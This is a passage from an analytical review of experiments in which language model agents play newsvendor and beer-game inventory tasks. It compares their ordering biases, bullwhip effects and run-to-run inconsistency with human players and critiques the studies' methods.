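The correlation is 0.20 when b is 0.02, and 0.87 when b is 0.5. In a game of 20 rounds, like the one Zhao and colleagues ran, a correlation of 0.20 would be hard to tell from zero, because chance alone often produces correlations of that size.

The next table adds a third seller, who orders 151 after above-average demand and 149 after below-average demand. The last column shows the expected profit lost to variation in the orders, which is 0.02 francs times their variance.

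| Rule | Rounds with a move toward demand | Correlation with last demand | Standard deviation of orders | Profit lost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close 2% of the gap | 100% | 0.20 | 9 | 1.5 francs |
| Close half the gap | 100% | 0.87 | 50 | 50 francs |
| Order 151 or 149 | 50% | 0.87 | 1 | 0.02 francs |

Neither measure tracks how much harm chasing does. A model that made small adjustments every round would count as a heavy chaser under Liu and colleagues' measure and as nearly unbiased under Zhao and colleagues' measure.

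The sizes of the adjustments could settle the question, but the chart and verbal descriptions that Liu and colleagues published do not. They describe GPT-4 and LLaMA-8B as making disproportionately large changes after small errors, and GPT-4o's changes as proportionate to the error and "moderate", which could mean 5 units or 50.

They also measured how much of the variation in order changes the last error explains (the R²), and how this differed between the early and late rounds. For GPT-4o on the high-margin product, the difference was 0.93. Since an R² lies between 0 and 1, the last error must have explained at least 93% of the variation in one half of the game and at most 7% in the other. The figure's minus sign suggests that the early rounds had the high value. So GPT-4o was following demand for part of the game and then apparently stopped. The R² doesn't show how large its adjustments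 were, because a seller who always closes 2% of the gap and one who always closes 50% would both have an R² of 1.

GPT-4o does not always chase demand heavily. In the test by Feng and colleagues, its orders stayed close to the optimum for 30 rounds. A seller who moved each order halfway toward the latest demand could not have stayed that close.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a memory of several past rounds, but the prompt template from Liu and colleagues includes only the latest round. Liu and colleagues attribute their models' behavior to an attention mechanism that gives recent inputs too much weight. But unless their software also kept the earlier conversation, the models had no older demand figures to compare with the latest one.

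### Does the first product shape orders for the second?

Liu and colleagues also looked for a presentation-order effect, in which habits formed on one product persist after a switch to the other. When GPT-4 began with the high-margin product, it moved toward demand 77.5% of the time in the first four rounds and 80% of the time early in the low-margin phase that followed. They interpreted the similar rates as carry-over because, they argued, a purely reactive model would have changed its behaviour sharply.

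This reasoning is backwards, because we would expect similar rates if there were no carry-over. The switch changes the cost of a wodget but not the distribution of demand, so a model that simply chases demand should do so equally often before and after. Over ten runs, the rates of 77.5% and 80% amount to 31 and 32 decisions out of 40.

The students' rates were just as steady. Those who began with the high-margin product moved toward demand in 27.1% of decisions in the seven rounds before the switch and 27.9% in the first seven scored rounds after it. Schweitzer and Cachon found that which product came first had no significant effect on how much the students ordered.

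With lognormal demand, GPT-4o's rate halved after the switch, from 85.7% to 42.9%. Liu and colleagues count this drop as a sign of carry-over too. If both a steady rate and a halved rate support the hypothesis, few results could have counted against it.

A better test is to compare orders for the same product when it comes first and when it comes second. The adjustment scores that Liu and colleagues report for anchoring make this possible. Converted into average orders under uniform demand, they are:

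| Model | High-margin, played first | High-margin, played second | Low-margin, played first | Low-margin, played second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 181 | 184 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 180 | 172 | 158 | 179 |
| LLaMA-8B | 147 | 149 | 160 | 157 |

Here GPT-4o does seem to have carried over some of its earlier order level. It ordered 21 more low-margin units when it switched from the high-margin product, where it had been ordering 180, and 8 fewer high-margin units when it switched from the low-margin product. The prompt repeats the previous order each round, so a model that adjusts from that number could keep its orders closer to the old level. The differences for the other two models are small. Liu and colleagues don't report the spread across the ten runs for these scores, so even the 21-unit difference could be partly luck.

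Their human comparison for this test is wrong. They list 0.24 and −0.27 as adjustment scores for people who started with the low-margin product, but in Schweitzer and Cachon's paper those numbers are the average scores for moving toward and away from the last demand, which is a different measure.

### Learning without the formula

The models learned little from feedback when demand was uniform, and the results look much the same for the other two kinds of demand. For runs where the models were not given the formula for the best order, Liu and colleagues report 18 trends in the size of the error, one for each combination of model, product and kind of demand. The error grew in ten cases and shrank in eight, and in all but one it changed by less than 0.8 units a round.

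The exception is GPT-4 with the high-margin product and lognormal demand, where the error shrank by 1.9 units a round, or about 27 units over the game. Liu and colleagues call this some capacity for self-correction. To fall that far, the error must have started at around 27 units or more, yet GPT-4's average order in this condition was only 3 units above the best order. The average is misleading because orders that were too high and too low largely cancelled out.

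The students' software let them review all their past results, but this feedback may have made some students' orders worse. Three students started with the best order for the low-margin product, 75 units, and two of them later ordered more. Four started with the best order for the high-margin product, 225 units, and two of them later ordered less. A model that sees only one past round has even less to learn from, so its flat results are weak evidence about whether it could learn from a longer sales history.

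### When demand really does change

Reacting to recent sales is a mistake only if demand is stable, and a firm usually doesn't know whether it is. Baek and colleagues tested newer models on this problem, giving them past sales but not the demand distribution. The table shows profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. Deliveries are immediate and the critical fractile is one half, so judging demand correctly matters most. The comparison is a standard stock rule that weights all past demand equally.

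| Demand | Stock rule | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 78% | 62% | 72% | 75% |
| One lasting increase | 71% | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| One lasting decrease | 57% | 54% | 61% | 72% |
| Rising trend | 51% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Falling trend | 51% | 69% | 71% | 79% |

All three models do worse than the rule when demand is stable and nearly always do better when demand changes. The rule is a weak baseline for changing demand, since a forecast that gave recent sales more weight would also adapt faster. Each figure averages only eight demand histories. Still, the same tendency to react loses GPT-5 Mini 3 points in the first row and gains it 26 in the fourth.

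One of Gemini's runs shows how the mistake happens. Demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and in period 9 it reached 145. Demand that high should occur about once in 28 periods. Gemini treated this as a shift to a new level of demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Actual demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

The agents in this test could write notes that stayed in the prompt for later periods, and Gemini had recorded a shift in one that was only noise. It lowered its estimate in period 12, and in period 14 it noted a downward trend, which was also noise. This carry-over is more literal than the kind Liu and colleagues looked for, because the model's earlier misreading became part of the information it used later.

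Gemini responded more cautiously when demand actually doubled, from 100 to 200. It treated the first high figure, 273, as a possible outlier. After a second high figure, it treated the increase as real and planned for an average of about 220.

### Profit wording and cost wording

When Zhao and colleagues described the newsvendor problem in terms of losses instead of profits, the models' risk preferences did not reverse, although an earlier test had suggested they might. According to Zhao and colleagues, Ma, Zhang and Saunders gave GPT a written scenario in 2023 about a disease outbreak, and it preferred the certain option when the outcomes were gains and the gamble when they were losses.

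The models' lack of a reversal doesn't show that they are less biased than people, who behave similarly in this task. Schultz, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Framing in Inventory Decisions*, tried to use framing to improve human orders. They found a reversal only in the treatments that asked a single question. It did not appear in the four other treatments or an exploratory experiment, where participants answered several questions. Zhao and colleagues ran 20 rounds, so their results are best compared with the human results from several questions. They did not test a single-question version, which might have produced the reversal.

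When Feng and colleagues told GPT-4o and two Claude models to seek or avoid risk, the models' orders rose or fell accordingly, though they still varied less than human orders. Telling an ordering agent to be cautious will therefore probably affect its orders more than whether its goal mentions profit or cost.

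## Do supply chains run by language model agents produce the bullwhip effect?

Supply chains run by models from 2024 and 2025 usually produce the bullwhip effect, but the evidence on newer models is mixed. In a November 2026 experiment, four recent models placed orders that varied less than customer demand, until a typhoon warning led most of them to stockpile. In another experiment that month, three smaller models amplified swings in demand many times over, though apparently for a different reason than people do.

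### How agents play the beer game

Usually four agents, all using the same model, each run one stage of the supply chain, and an ordinary program does the accounting. In each round the program moves the shipments, sends every agent a written description of its position, reads an order from the reply and passes it upstream. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulates 11 such chains for 48 weeks each. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) gives a model only one stage and uses fixed equations for the other three, so it can't show how several agents amplify one another's orders.

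Unlike a human player, who can recall last week's order, a language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent has only the information the program puts in its message. The experiments differ a lot in what they provide. Zhao and colleagues added a memory of earlier observations and orders. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, sent one self-contained message per round and read the order from square brackets at the end of the reply. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* gave agents their stock, their backlog, the total they had ordered but not yet received, and one line for every past day. The agents replied in a fixed format with a whole number and a one-sentence reason. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, showed each agent its last six periods and a public message board.

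Researchers also measure amplification in different ways, so their numbers are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues divide the standard deviation at one stage by the standard deviation at the stage below it. The typhoon study and Amar divide the variance of a stage's orders by the variance of customer demand. Suppose the retailer's orders vary exactly as much as customer demand, and the standard deviation then doubles at each of the next three stages. The factory's amplification is 2 on the first measure and 64 on the second.

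### The best newsvendor was the worst beer game player

All five models that Zhao and colleagues tested amplified the variability of demand. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had ordered optimally in the newsvendor problem, amplified it most, with standard deviation ratios of 19.2 and 28.6 between neighboring stages. The people in Croson and Donohue's experiment had a ratio of only about 1.3 per link, calculated from a roughly 5.4-fold increase in variance over three links.

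A ratio can also be very high because the lower stage's orders barely vary, so it helps to look at costs too. The next table shows costs alongside the newsvendor results. The published stockout rates for the beer game are all above 1, which is impossible for a share of periods, so the last column assumes that the stockout and turnover figures were swapped.

| Model | Newsvendor anchor factor (best: 0) | Beer game cost per period | Periods out of stock |
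|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | about 0 | 30.4 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 20.7 | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.70–0.74 | 21.3 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.925–1 | 15.1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 14.7 | 2% |

The models' supply chain ranking is almost the reverse of their newsvendor ranking. DeepSeek-V3, which moved its newsvendor orders in the wrong direction, ran the supply chain with the lowest costs. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that a good newsvendor score doesn't guarantee good performance in a supply chain.

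A newsvendor can apply one formula to numbers in the prompt, but a beer game player also has to account for orders placed in earlier rounds. The reversal may have a single cause. A model that always orders close to mean demand does badly as a newsvendor because its orders don't reflect the margin, but the same habit keeps orders steady in a beer game with stable demand. A model that responds fully to every gap between its stock and its target does well when the gap is real, but it orders the same goods several times if it doesn't count those already on the way. Zhao and colleagues attribute the amplification to overestimated demand and did not test this alternative.

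### How the swings compare with people's

Jiang and colleagues used Croson and Donohue's version of the beer game, in which customer demand is uniform between 0 and 8. They compared two basic models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Within each model family, they tested a chain of basic agents, a chain of reasoning agents, and four mixed chains, each with one reasoning agent at a different stage. Each chain played 32 games of 20 rounds.

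The bullwhip effect appeared in all of them. The table shows how much individual players' orders varied in the unmixed chains, and how much students' orders varied in the two-university replication that Katok and Hyndman describe. The third column is the median divided by 6.67, the variance of customer demand.

| Who ordered | Median order variance | Multiple of demand variance | Mean order variance |
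|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 4.6 | 1,148 |
| Students, UT Dallas | 20.5 | 3.1 | 8,434 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 3.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 2.8 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 29.4 |

By the medians, the basic models were about as variable as the Dallas students, and only the reasoning models were clearly steadier. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents were far more stable than people. That is true of the means, but a few very erratic students inflate the human means.

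It is harder to say how much the swings grew along the chain. Jiang and colleagues write that order variance increased by 74% to 82%, depending on the models, but it is unclear what these percentages measure. If they are average increases at each link, three links multiply the variance by 5.3 to 6.1, close to the human figure of 5.4. If they are increases over the whole chain, the agents amplified the variance much less than people did. They could also be the share of links at which variance rose, which was 82% in Croson and Donohue's experiment.

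In the mixed chains, putting one reasoning agent at the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that stage's costs but raised the total for the chain. Jiang and colleagues call this self-interested behavior and treat it as a human-like bias. But they gave each agent the goal of minimizing its own costs and prompted it to decide "solely" from local information, whereas human players in the standard game try to lower the team's costs. An agent that pursues its assigned goal isn't showing a bias, so these runs are weak evidence of selfishness.

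### Do agents count what they have already ordered?

The other bias Jiang and colleagues report is short-sightedness, by which they mean neglect of the supply line. The typhoon study has since cited their paper as evidence that language model agents, like people, fail to count the supply line fully.

The evidence is a regression of each agent's orders on its stock, its supply line, the orders it received and a few other variables. In every line-up, agents cut their next order by less for a case on the way than for a case in stock (p < 0.001). But the paper and its short conference version, *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (2026), report only p-values, which don't show whether an agent ignores the supply line or counts 90% of it.

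Jiang and colleagues ran the same test on two ordering programs that had learned by trial and error in the simulation, without any human text. Both also underweighted the supply line, so the pattern is not unique to people and language models.

The prompt may be part of the cause. It instructs the agents to rely on their demand, inventory, backlog and arriving deliveries, but omits goods that the supplier owes and has not yet shipped. If the state description also omitted them, an agent without a memory could not have counted them, however well it reasoned.

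*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows one round of a game in which the prompt does include goods ordered but not yet received. In round 7 the retailer had 8 units in stock, 12 arriving, and 36 that the wholesaler still owed. Those 56 units were enough for 14 rounds of average demand, but the retailer ordered 12 more.

The wholesaler's order was worse. It owed the retailer 36 units and expected orders of 12 a round, so it ordered 36 + 2 × 12 = 60 "to cover both backlog and future demand". It did not subtract the 160 units the distributor already owed it, which is the same error Sterman's diner makes by ordering more meals without counting those already ordered.

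But in the same round, the distributor had the same kind of information and did subtract its supply line. It calculated that it needed 320 units, subtracted the 208 it was still owed, and ordered 112. The manufacturer then ordered 256, although customers never buy more than 8 units a round.

Two features of this game make it a poor test of the models' own tendencies. The prompt told the agents to avoid stockouts "at all costs" and to place larger orders early. When Wang and colleagues instead asked the agents to balance stockouts against holding costs, variance amplification at the manufacturer fell from about 54,000 times to 109 times. The program also appears to track shipments incorrectly. The order and sales figures imply that the prompt's list of arriving deliveries left out 8 units on their way to the wholesaler and 20 on their way to the distributor.

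The typhoon study offers better evidence, because its prompt gives the supply line as a single number and the paper reports the weights. In the table below, the second column is the weight on the supply line divided by the weight on stock. The third column is the share of any stock gap that the player or agent tries to close each period. The ranges cover the four stages.

| Who ordered | Supply line counted | Stock gap closed per period |
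|---|---|---|
| Sterman's players | 34% | 26% |
| Croson and Donohue's players | about 13% | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 13–28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 18–25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 14–25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% and 27% at two stages, none at the other two | 6–8% |

Three of the four models give too little weight to the supply line, but the error is much smaller than in people. The program had already added up the outstanding orders for the models, so the remaining error lies in how they used the total.

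Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, ordered slightly more at the retailer and the factory when more was already on the way, which goes beyond ordinary human neglect of the supply line. This may be because the supply line is roughly the sum of the last few orders, so an agent that tends to repeat its recent orders will appear to order more in response to a larger supply line. The regression controls for the previous day's order but not for earlier ones.

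Whether the agents' neglect of the supply line is the same error humans make therefore depends on the experiment. For the older models, missing or scattered information could explain much of the neglect. For the newer models, some neglect remains even when the information is complete, and how much depends heavily on the model. Nobody has yet kept the model fixed and changed only how the prompt displays the supply line. The typhoon study proposes such a test, in which the prompt shows each agent its stock and supply line as one combined figure.

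### Steady orders until a storm warning

Newer models seem to produce a weaker bullwhip effect. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found pronounced swings with many older models and much lower costs with newer reasoning models. In the typhoon study, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every stage when the weather was normal. By comparison, a formula based on Sterman's players gave ratios of order variance to demand variance that rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory, and a well-tuned base-stock policy stayed between 1.06 and 1.19.

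Orders can become somewhat more variable from one stage to the next even when the ratios are below 1, but these chains did not have the large swings in upstream orders that people produce.

This holds even for Sonnet 5.5, which hardly counted its supply line. Neglecting the supply line causes large swings only when the agent also reacts strongly to shortages. Faced with a shortage of 20 cases, Sterman's factory manager, who tried to close 65% of the gap each week, would have ordered 39 before the first delivery arrived. An agent that tries to close 7% of the gap each day, with a four-day delay, would order fewer than 6 before its first delivery.

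The prompt gave every agent the distribution of customer demand, its own full record and the goal of lowering the whole chain's costs, which may partly explain the steady orders. Steady orders did not always keep costs low, as the next table shows. The Opus and Sonnet chains cost 44% and 77% more than the base-stock chain, mainly because they held more stock.

The main experiment then added a typhoon that threatened the port through which the third stage, an importer, received its goods. On day 11, every company learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. A sensible response was small. The best rule tested added half the expected shortage to the importer's target, changed nothing at the other stages, and saved about 1% of the chain's cost. The base-stock chain in the table adds the full expected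 shortage.

| Chain | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered, days 11–15 | Change in expected cost due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-stock policy | 593 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The extra orders are those placed when the update described the storm as approaching. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, since there were only ten demand histories, but Opus and Sonnet had higher costs in all ten. On average, no model's chain benefited from the warning, even when the port closed.

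Retailers and wholesalers added to the trouble by stocking up too, although they did not depend directly on the port. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler emptied the importer's stock just before and during the closure, and the importer's backlog tripled. The Sonnet agents also kept ordering heavily while the port was shut. With the storm approaching and the port closing, the importer's and factory's orders varied 1.47 and 1.43 times as much as customer demand. This bullwhip was modest, since the base-stock importer reached 1.38 under the same conditions, and the agents' expensive mistake was ordering too much, too late and at the wrong stages.

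All four models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more time to work through the problem.

### Swings caused by ordering in batches

Amar found much larger swings with three small reasoning models, also set to low reasoning effort. The setting was harsher in some ways: unfilled orders were lost, companies could not spend more cash than they had, and customers wanted about 12 units a period, give or take 3. Orders took three periods to arrive. The table shows variance relative to customer demand in games without disruptions, averaged over three demand histories.

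| Who ordered | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Decisions to order nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that passes on each order | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Base-stock policy with a moving target | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |

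The base-stock policy amplifies demand here because it keeps revising its target from recent orders, so a ratio above 1 is not by itself evidence of a human-like mistake. GLM and Luna were steadier than this policy at the factory. Luna's swings were about as large at the retailer as at the supplier, which is not the usual bullwhip pattern.

The last column suggests that Luna ran its stock down and then reordered in large lots. One of its retailers did this, ordering 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, and its stated reasons referred to incoming shipments as well as stock. Luna often ordered nothing, whereas a player who neglected the supply line would keep ordering while goods were on the way.

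Batching like this easily produces high ratios. Alternating orders of 24 and 0 average 12 units, the same as demand, but have a variance of 144. If demand stays within 3 units of 12, its variance is at most 9, so the ratio is at least 16. Each company had little reason to avoid batching, because storage cost only $1 per unit per period on goods that the retailer bought for $100, but there was also no fixed cost of ordering to justify it.

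The exact figures are unreliable. When Amar reran Luna's games with the same customer demand but added a fire at the supplier's plant, one supplier's ratio rose from 8 to 134. DeepSeek's ratios exceeded those of the base-stock policy at every stage in both of its runs, so that comparison is more reliable than the others.

### When the software causes the failure

Some apparent ordering errors come from the program that calls the model. In the first round of Amar's experiment, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls returned no usable answer, and the program recorded each as an order for zero units. A missing order followed by a large catch-up order looks just like erratic purchasing. Amar then raised the limit on reply length, but seven calls still failed in the round that produced the table above.

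In a more serious case, *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) reports that "collaborative" AI agents did worse than a chain without AI. The simulated chain had a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer, and ran for 150 days with average demand of 10 units a day. Without AI, a fixed base-stock policy met only about 11% or 12% of demand under various disruptions. Early collaborative versions often met less than 5%, because the manufacturer hoarded stock while the retailer ran out.

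A programming error caused the hoarding. In these versions the manufacturer ordered on behalf of the retailer, but the code had no step that sent the goods on. Once Dhar added that step and new stock targets, the chain met all demand. The targets, of 100, 150 and 200 units, were already in the text file that the system searched. A Python function wrote the responses to disruptions, which a language model would normally do. Dhar reports no bullwhip ratio, and the experiment provides almost no evidence of how a language model would choose an order.

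## Do reasoning models beat people, and do they order consistently?

Several recent models run the beer game at a lower cost than the average student team, but a few very costly games raise the student average, so a typical team does better than that average. The models are also inconsistent. When a model plays the game 30 times with identical customer demand, its worst run can cost more than twice its average.

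### Twelve student games

Long and colleagues compared the costs of beer game chains run by language model agents with the costs of chains run by Georgia Tech students in class. Each AI-run chain played the game 30 times, with the standard jump in customer demand. The table shows average total costs over 20 weeks, before the researchers added aids such as shared data or spending limits.

| Who played | Average cost | Against the mean student team ($3,207) | Against the median student team ($1,735) |
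|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | +266% | +577% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | +121% | +309% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | −33% | +23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | −35% | +20% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | −77% | −58% |

The paper describes its human benchmark as 12 cohorts with more than 100 students, but its appendix lists only 12 games. Long and colleagues dropped one game as an anomaly because it cost $208,920. Costs in the other 11 range from $696 to $8,785, and four expensive games pull the mean far above the median. Seven of the 11 teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average. Including the dropped game would have raised the student mean to about $20,350 and made GPT-5 mini's average cost look 89% lower than the students'.

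A few bad runs probably raise a model's mean cost too, so comparing that mean with the students' median slightly understates the model's performance. The paper doesn't give the models' medians. Even so, GPT-5 mini's advantage over a typical team is doubtful. Qwen-3 4B's advantage is much more certain, since only one student team had a lower cost than the model's average.

Long and colleagues defend using students by citing earlier beer game studies in which students and managers did about equally well. In Croson and Donohue's informal session, logistics managers likewise amplified orders only slightly less often than students. A bigger problem is that students playing in class are mostly beginners, while a model used by a firm would normally replace a buyer who has ordering software. Sterman's teams had costs about ten times those of a simple ordering rule. If the Georgia Tech teams did as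 badly relative to the rule, Qwen's costs would still be more than twice the rule's.

### Is reasoning the reason?

Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-5 mini's orders led to costs 70% lower than GPT-4o mini's, and Llama 4 Maverick's led to costs 82% lower than Llama 3.3 70B's. Long and colleagues credit the newer models' ability to reason, but their evidence for this is mixed.

The paper classifies Llama 4 Maverick as a reasoning model, although Meta did not release it as one. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which is a reasoning model, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. The text attributes the best result, $728, to Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists it under "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct", an older model that does not reason before it answers. The text is probably right, because the later experiments also use Qwen-3 4B, but the 77% saving is weak evidence for reasoning until someone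 corrects the table. The appendix also lists the same average cost, $7,093, for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, which looks like a copying error.

Jiang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, within model families, and found that the reasoning models' orders were steadier. Reasoning seems to help, but the size of the cost drop in Long and colleagues' study reflects everything that changed between model generations.

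No published study seems to have repeated the student comparison with models from the second half of 2026. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* tested newer models, but its human comparison was a formula based on Sterman's players.

### Same demand, different orders

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary across weeks within one game. To study reliability, Long and colleagues compare orders for the same week across repeated games with the same AI-run supply chain. They use the term "agent bullwhip" for differences between these games that grow upstream and over time.

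Suppose a factory agent orders 4, 30, 0 and 30 cases in successive weeks and repeats those orders in every game. It has a severe bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip. If it instead orders 10 cases in week 15 of one game and 40 in the same week of the next, with identical customer demand, the difference counts toward agent bullwhip.

Long and colleagues measure the growth with two ratios. The first divides the variance of one stage's orders across all runs in a given week by the variance at the next stage downstream in the same week. The second divides a stage's variance in one week by its variance the week before. A ratio above 1 means that orders differ more between runs at the upstream stage, for the first ratio, or in the later week, for the second.

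Across 30 runs of Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 were nearly the same. Orders varied more at the wholesaler and most at the distributor and factory. The variation also grew over the weeks, because an early difference in orders changes the stock and backlog that the agent sees later.

This variation shows up in total costs. The next table uses 25-week games, which Long and colleagues chose because unreliability matters more over a longer period. The third column is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

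| Who played | Average cost | Spread between games | Most expensive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Student teams (6) | $6,239 | 90% | $14,755 |

The student figures come from the individual games in the appendix, which gives their average as $6,739. They again exclude one extreme team, whose costs apparently rose from $6,259 in week 20 to $79,879 in week 25.

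A percentage spread can mislead when average costs differ a lot. In the 20-week games, the spread was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 42% for GPT-5 mini, but their standard deviations were almost the same, at $891 and $906. GPT-5 mini's percentage was higher because its average cost was much lower.

Costs also rose faster than the length of the game. Qwen's average cost was $728 after 20 weeks and $1,585 after 25, so the last five weeks cost more than the first 20 combined, although these figures may come from separate sets of runs. The six student teams showed the same pattern, averaging $2,903 at week 20 and $6,239 at week 25. Customer demand had changed only once, in week 5, but neither the people nor the models had settled down.

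### How much of the variation comes from the agent?

In practice, orders vary both because demand varies and because the agent may respond differently to the same demand. Long and colleagues separate these parts with a standard identity:

variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance of orders within a demand pattern.

In a hypothetical example, two demand patterns are equally likely, and two games are played under each. In week 10, the factory orders 8 in one game and 12 in the other under the quiet pattern, and 14 and 26 under the busy pattern.

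| Demand pattern | Orders in week 10 | Average | Variance around that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8, 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Busy | 14, 26 | 20 | 36 |

The two averages, 10 and 20, have a variance of 25, which is the part due to demand. The variances within the patterns average (4 + 36) / 2 = 20, which is the part due to the agent. The two parts add up to 45, the variance of all four orders.

Long and colleagues held demand fixed in their repeated runs, so all the variation in orders came from the agents. They also ran a version in which customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still varied, more so upstream and later in the game. These tests show that the agents themselves cause variation, but not how large it would be relative to the variation from demand in a real supply chain.

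To explain the growth upstream, Long and colleagues use a simple mathematical model. Each stage follows a base-stock policy whose target is θ times its demand forecast, plus a random error. The forecast moves a fraction λ of the way toward the latest order from downstream. Each stage then multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

With a two-week delivery delay, a common choice is θ = 3, which gives Γ = 2.6 when λ = 0.2. A random error with a variance of 1 in the retailer's target adds 2 to the variance of its orders, because the retailer orders too much one week and corrects for it the next. The wholesaler amplifies this added variance and introduces its own error, and each supplier further up the chain does the same.

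| Stage | Variance of orders if forecasts react (λ = 0.2) | Variance if forecasts never change (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | at least 2.0 | 2 |
| Wholesaler | at least 7.2 | 4 |
| Distributor | at least 20.7 | 6 |
| Factory | at least 55.9 | 8 |

An error of about one case in each target therefore gives the factory's orders a standard deviation of at least 7.5 cases, even when customer demand is constant. The agents in this model count their supply line in full, so agent bullwhip can arise without the mistake that Sterman found in people, although that mistake would probably make it worse.

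### Why didn't voting help?

Long and colleagues tried to reduce noise in the model's answers by sampling 10 for every order and using the most common one, then did the same with 100. Neither version made the runs noticeably more alike, and extreme orders remained. They conclude that the cause is a poor ordering policy, which overreacts to backlogs and neglects the supply line, and that more samples only repeat the same poor reasoning.

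This explanation is incomplete. Every game starts from the same position, so a model that made the same mistake every time would produce 30 identical bad games. For the games to differ, the votes must sometimes have different results.

Suppose an agent facing a shortage answers "8 cases" 60% of the time and "20 cases" 40% of the time. A majority vote over 10 samples selects 8 about 73% of the time, with ties broken at random, and a vote over 100 selects it about 98% of the time. But a 25-week game with four agents involves 100 decisions. If each vote had a 2% chance of selecting the less likely answer, only 13% of games would have no deviation. After the first deviation, stock, backlogs and all later prompts differ. When the two answers are equally likely, voting doesn't make the choice more consistent, however many samples it uses.

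So the instability probably comes from some randomness that starts a difference and a policy that makes it bigger. Voting failed, which suggests that the model often has several competing answers to the same situation. Long and colleagues later found that training steadies the orders, which also suggests that the policy contributes.

Averaging answers could still make orders more consistent. A majority vote jumps between 8 and 20, but the average of 100 answers would stay within about one case of 12.8. In Long and colleagues' model, the agent part of the variance is proportional to the variance of the random errors, so averaging 100 independent errors would cut it to a hundredth at every stage. They did not test averaging, and it would not fix a bad policy, since it could produce the same poor order every week.

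Missing information may also have contributed to the poor policy. The standard prompt gives an agent its stock, its backlog, the latest order from downstream, the last order it placed and the last delivery it received. The prompt also has an optional slot for goods in the pipeline, but Long and colleagues seem to have filled it only in separate tests. If so, the agents in the standard runs saw at most one of the several orders they were waiting for, and may have seemed to neglect the supply line partly because they lacked information about it.

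### Is inconsistency a human bias?

Ordering too close to mean demand and ignoring the supply line are biases because they push orders in a predictable direction. Agent bullwhip is how much orders differ between runs, and a decision maker with a lot of it could still be right on average. It is better to treat it as a separate kind of error, though biases can amplify it.

Costs varied among the student teams too, by 90% of the mean over 25 weeks, which is far more than for any model. But those teams were made up of different people, while the 30 runs of GPT-5 mini all used one model. The closest human equivalent would be one team playing the game 30 times and forgetting each game before the next.

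Variation between teams is more naturally compared with variation between models. For the five models in the first table, the standard deviation of average costs is 97% of the mean, close to the 93% for the 11 student teams over the same 20 weeks. This comparison is rough because researchers chose the five models rather than sampling them at random.

A fairer test would put one person or one model at a single stage and let fixed rules run the other three, as *EnterpriseBench* does for models in its 25-step beer game. Any difference between runs would then start with the player being tested. Researchers could repeat the same stock position several times, hidden among others so that people wouldn't recognise it, and measure how much each player's orders vary. They could also calculate Long and colleagues' two ratios for student teams that faced the same demand, to see whether differences between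 human games grow upstream in the same way. No published study seems to have done either.

### A wider test: InventoryBench

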